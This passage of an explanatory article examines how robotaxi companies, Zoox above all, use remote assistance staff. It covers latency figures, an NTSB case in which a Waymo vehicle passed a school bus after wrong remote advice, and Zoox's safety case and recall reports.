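4. Latency varied widely, which suggests that each company decides for itself how much delay is safe.
5. Every company claimed that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this.

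The second and third findings do not apply to Zoox. The other three do.

Markey's office argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The frequency of help indicates how much a service depends on people, but not, by itself, who is driving. An ADS that needed advice at every intersection could still do all the steering and braking. It would meet the SAE definition, though few passengers would call it autonomous.

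Waymo justified withholding the numbers by calling them trade secrets. May Mobility gave a better reason when it told Markey that companies have no standard way to count sessions, so their figures could mislead. A regulator could fix that by defining what counts as a session.

Only Tesla said its remote staff may drive its vehicles, at up to 10 mph. They can take over only when a vehicle is stopped or nearly stopped. Self Driving Cars 360 lists two Tesla crashes that happened while a remote operator was in control, one into a metal fence and one into a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

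### Can the ADS refuse bad advice?

The companies' main reply to Markey was that advice is not control, because the ADS can refuse it.

This answer is convincing when the advice is a path, because the ADS can detect whether the path is clear. Waymo pointed Markey to a video in which its vehicle waits for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested route. Zoox's vehicles also have a second collision-checking system, which uses its own perception to determine whether a planned path is safe.

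The answer is weaker when the vehicle relies on a person to identify something. A case in Austin, Texas, shows why. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No," and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

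The ADS was driving throughout, so this was not remote driving, but it followed wrong advice and broke Texas law as a result. It probably did so because it had requested guidance on what it was uncertain about, and so had little to check the answer against. A collision check might not have helped either, because the lane ahead may have been clear.

Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US license or was looking at outdated images because of high latency. The NTSB has not reported on either point, but it said the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain this mistake.

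The findings are preliminary, and NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report could take 12 to 24 months. Talk1370 reports in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* that the agency has begun looking into another Waymo vehicle that passed an Austin school bus on March 25.

The January case disproves any claim that Waymo's ADS always catches bad advice. It does not show how often Waymo's agents make mistakes, and it is not evidence about Zoox's software or tacticians. The case is still relevant to Zoox because the company told Markey that tacticians may help by "assessing the scene" but has not explained how its ADS checks such an assessment when the sensor data is inconclusive.

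### Is a third of a second too slow?

Zoox told the office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its worst-case latency is 333 milliseconds. The office warned that this may be too slow for a tactician to give accurate, useful guidance in a dangerous situation. The table shows the figures the office published.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
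| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centers, 250 ms from abroad | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

Markey's office cited research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Zoox's worst-case latency is slightly higher, but its tacticians do not drive the vehicles. The office also acknowledged that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

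Delay matters more for remote driving than for remote assistance because a remote driver has to react continuously. At 25 mph, a vehicle travels about 12 feet in 333 milliseconds, so a remote driver would see a pedestrian late and the command to brake would also arrive late. A vehicle that asks for assistance has usually stopped already. Developers have indicated that this is their normal practice, according to MITRE's report on operations centers, *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025).

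The tactician's thinking time is also much longer than the signal delay. If a tactician takes five seconds to study a scene and draw a path, a delay of a third of a second adds about 7%. A pedestrian could step into the path during those five seconds even if latency were zero, so the ADS has to check the path when the robotaxi starts to move.

Latency would matter more if a Zoox employee far from the vehicle used Rovebot operation, or if a remote assistant had to order a moving vehicle to stop. Zoox's figure is not enough to judge either case.

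Markey's office also noted that several companies' vehicles pull over if they lose their connection, and took this as a sign that the vehicles rely on remote staff. It is a sign that the service relies on them, but the vehicle still makes the stop by itself if it can find a safe place without help.

### Vehicles that do not know they need help

Remote assistance that starts with a request from the ADS has a basic weakness, because the ADS must first detect that it has a problem. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, lists this as the first of five challenges for the industry in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025). He argues that machine learning systems can be overconfident in situations unlike those in their training data.

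His examples include vehicles from two companies that drove into wet concrete. In a more serious case, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian and then, without waiting for remote help, dragged her while trying to move to a safer position. A remote worker who is waiting for a request can do nothing in such a case, however skilled or well rested.

The smoke incident behind Zoox's July 2026 recall fits this pattern. According to the recall report that NHTSA published, Zoox fixed the problem with new software. Adding tacticians would not have solved it unless they were watching the vehicle before it requested help.

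This also complicates Markey's demand for the rate of requests. A low rate could mean that a vehicle handles most situations well, or that it often fails to notice when it needs help. Koopman warns that measuring requests can harm safety if it pressures a company to reduce them. Publishing the rate would still be useful, but readers would need crash and stoppage data alongside it.

Koopman estimates that a person may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a dangerous scene and react, so remote staff usually cannot prevent an imminent crash. Koopman therefore considers remote help most reliable after the vehicle has made itself stable. Zoox similarly says that its tacticians do not have to respond in real time to avoid a collision.

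There is disagreement about whether remote assistance should be called driving. Koopman thinks that, with current systems, all remote assistance that involves moving the vehicle should probably count. He describes a Waymo vehicle in San Francisco that entered an intersection on a red light after a remote assistant told it the light was green. The resulting mishap involved a crossing vehicle and caused no serious injury. In Koopman's view, anyone whose input directly causes a crash is in some sense a driver.

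That definition is very broad. A construction worker who waves a car into the path of a truck helps cause the crash, but most people would not say the worker was driving. SAE International's definition depends on who performs the driving task, while Koopman is concerned with who shares responsibility for the result. A tactician can share that responsibility without driving. The company employs the tactician and runs the vehicle, so it should not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming either one.

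Koopman also predicts that robotaxis will need people for the rest of this decade and probably the next. His argument about the systems now on the road doesn't depend on this forecast.

### Counting human error

MITRE advises treating remote assistance as safety-critical until there is good evidence otherwise, even though Rudin and colleagues accept that a remote assistant never performs the dynamic driving task. They found that the line between safety-critical work and other work at operations centers is "not well-defined." They want the company to rigorously test any part of a center that affects vehicle safety and include that part in its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

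The researchers visited operations centers and thanked industry partners for supporting the research. These ties give them practical knowledge but make them less independent. Their advice is stricter than one might expect from the companies' replies to Markey.

Zoox has followed at least part of this approach. In August 2026, it published an outline of its safety case, which estimates how many miles its robotaxis would drive for each collision, injury and death (Zoox, 2026). The estimate combines the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and operations, including TeleGuidance. Zoox compares the result with human crash data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads it uses, and aims to be "significantly safer" than a human driver.

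The company must update the estimate before it releases safety-relevant software or changes its hardware or operations. For TeleGuidance, engineers look for ways that a tactician or the tool could fail. They use these scenarios to design the interface and to train and test tacticians. Zoox also estimates the risk from human error and tool malfunction and includes it in the total.

This is more candid than Zoox's letter to Markey. Wrong advice from tacticians would not add to the risk of a crash if the ADS caught every dangerous mistake, but Zoox evidently thinks the chance that it will miss one is worth counting.

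A simple formula shows what such an estimate needs:

**harmful events per mile = requests per mile × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers the ADS acts on × share of those that cause harm**

Suppose a vehicle makes one request every 20 miles, tacticians answer 1 in 1,000 wrongly, the ADS acts on 1 in 10 of the wrong answers, and 1 in 100 of the wrong answers it acts on causes harm. Wrong advice would then cause one harmful event every 20 million miles. If the ADS acted on every wrong answer, there would be one every 2 million miles. These numbers are invented, and Zoox's outline gives no values for the four quantities.

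Without values, outsiders can check Zoox's method but not its result. There is also little driving data to compare the result with. Zoox had driven about three million miles when it published the outline, while Waymo had passed 100 million miles over a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Fatal crashes are too rare for three million miles to show whether a robotaxi causes fewer than human drivers do.

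Waymo told Markey that over 127 million miles, its vehicles had 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Remote staff supported those vehicles, so the figure already includes the effects of their help and their mistakes. Relying on staff does not invalidate such a record, but it is a record of vehicles and staff working together, and the vehicles might do worse without them.

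### TeleGuidance in Zoox's recalls and crash reports

Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had none. Zoox referred him to its public crash reports and neither described such an incident nor ruled one out.

Two recall reports mention TeleGuidance. In one, about the smoke incident, Zoox told NHTSA that it had found no other such event and no injuries.

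The other recall began with a crash in San Francisco on May 8, 2025. A person on an e-scooter hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox paused its driverless operations and updated the software because the old version could lose track of a person lying beside a stopped or very slow vehicle.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox said the problem did not arise at higher speeds because the software was unlikely to lose track of a person while the vehicle was moving, and because a separate system detects impacts and alerts the TeleGuidance team "for closer review." Zoox was therefore counting on remote staff as a safeguard after a collision, even though it does not expect them to prevent one. Zoox did not say whether the system alerted a tactician in the San Francisco crash.

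Zoox has described how several other crashes began without attributing them to a tactician's advice. In June 2025, a robotaxi in Las Vegas braked almost to a stop at traffic cones and an SUV hit it from behind, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-11096*. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-15722* describes a similar crash in Austin in July 2026, after a robotaxi stopped for a pedestrian with a dog. Zoox also told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that a cyclist on an e-bike veered into a robotaxi's path in April 2025.

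These are only a few of Zoox's reports, so they don't rule out that bad advice has contributed to a crash. The Las Vegas case also shows that stopping for an unfamiliar obstacle can be risky, even if the vehicle later gets good advice.

### Rules on remote staff

On March 31, 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance operations. He accepted that remote staff are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. But he was concerned that companies were setting their own standards with too little oversight.

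His office wrote that no federal standards governed these operations. That was broadly true of the industry, but NHTSA sets conditions for Zoox's remote staff through the company's exemptions. Those conditions do not apply to Zoox's competitors.

NHTSA can also act when a vehicle's software has a safety defect. It opened an inquiry into how Waymo's vehicles behave around school buses in October 2025, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December to update their software. The Austin vehicle passed the school bus a month later. NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations when it finishes its own investigation, but it cannot force companies to follow them.

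California's DMV already has training requirements for remote staff. SB 1246, the 2026 bill on staffing ratios, could shorten waits during a surge in requests. But a staffing ratio would not have corrected the agent's answer about the school bus or made Zoox's software recognize the smoke.
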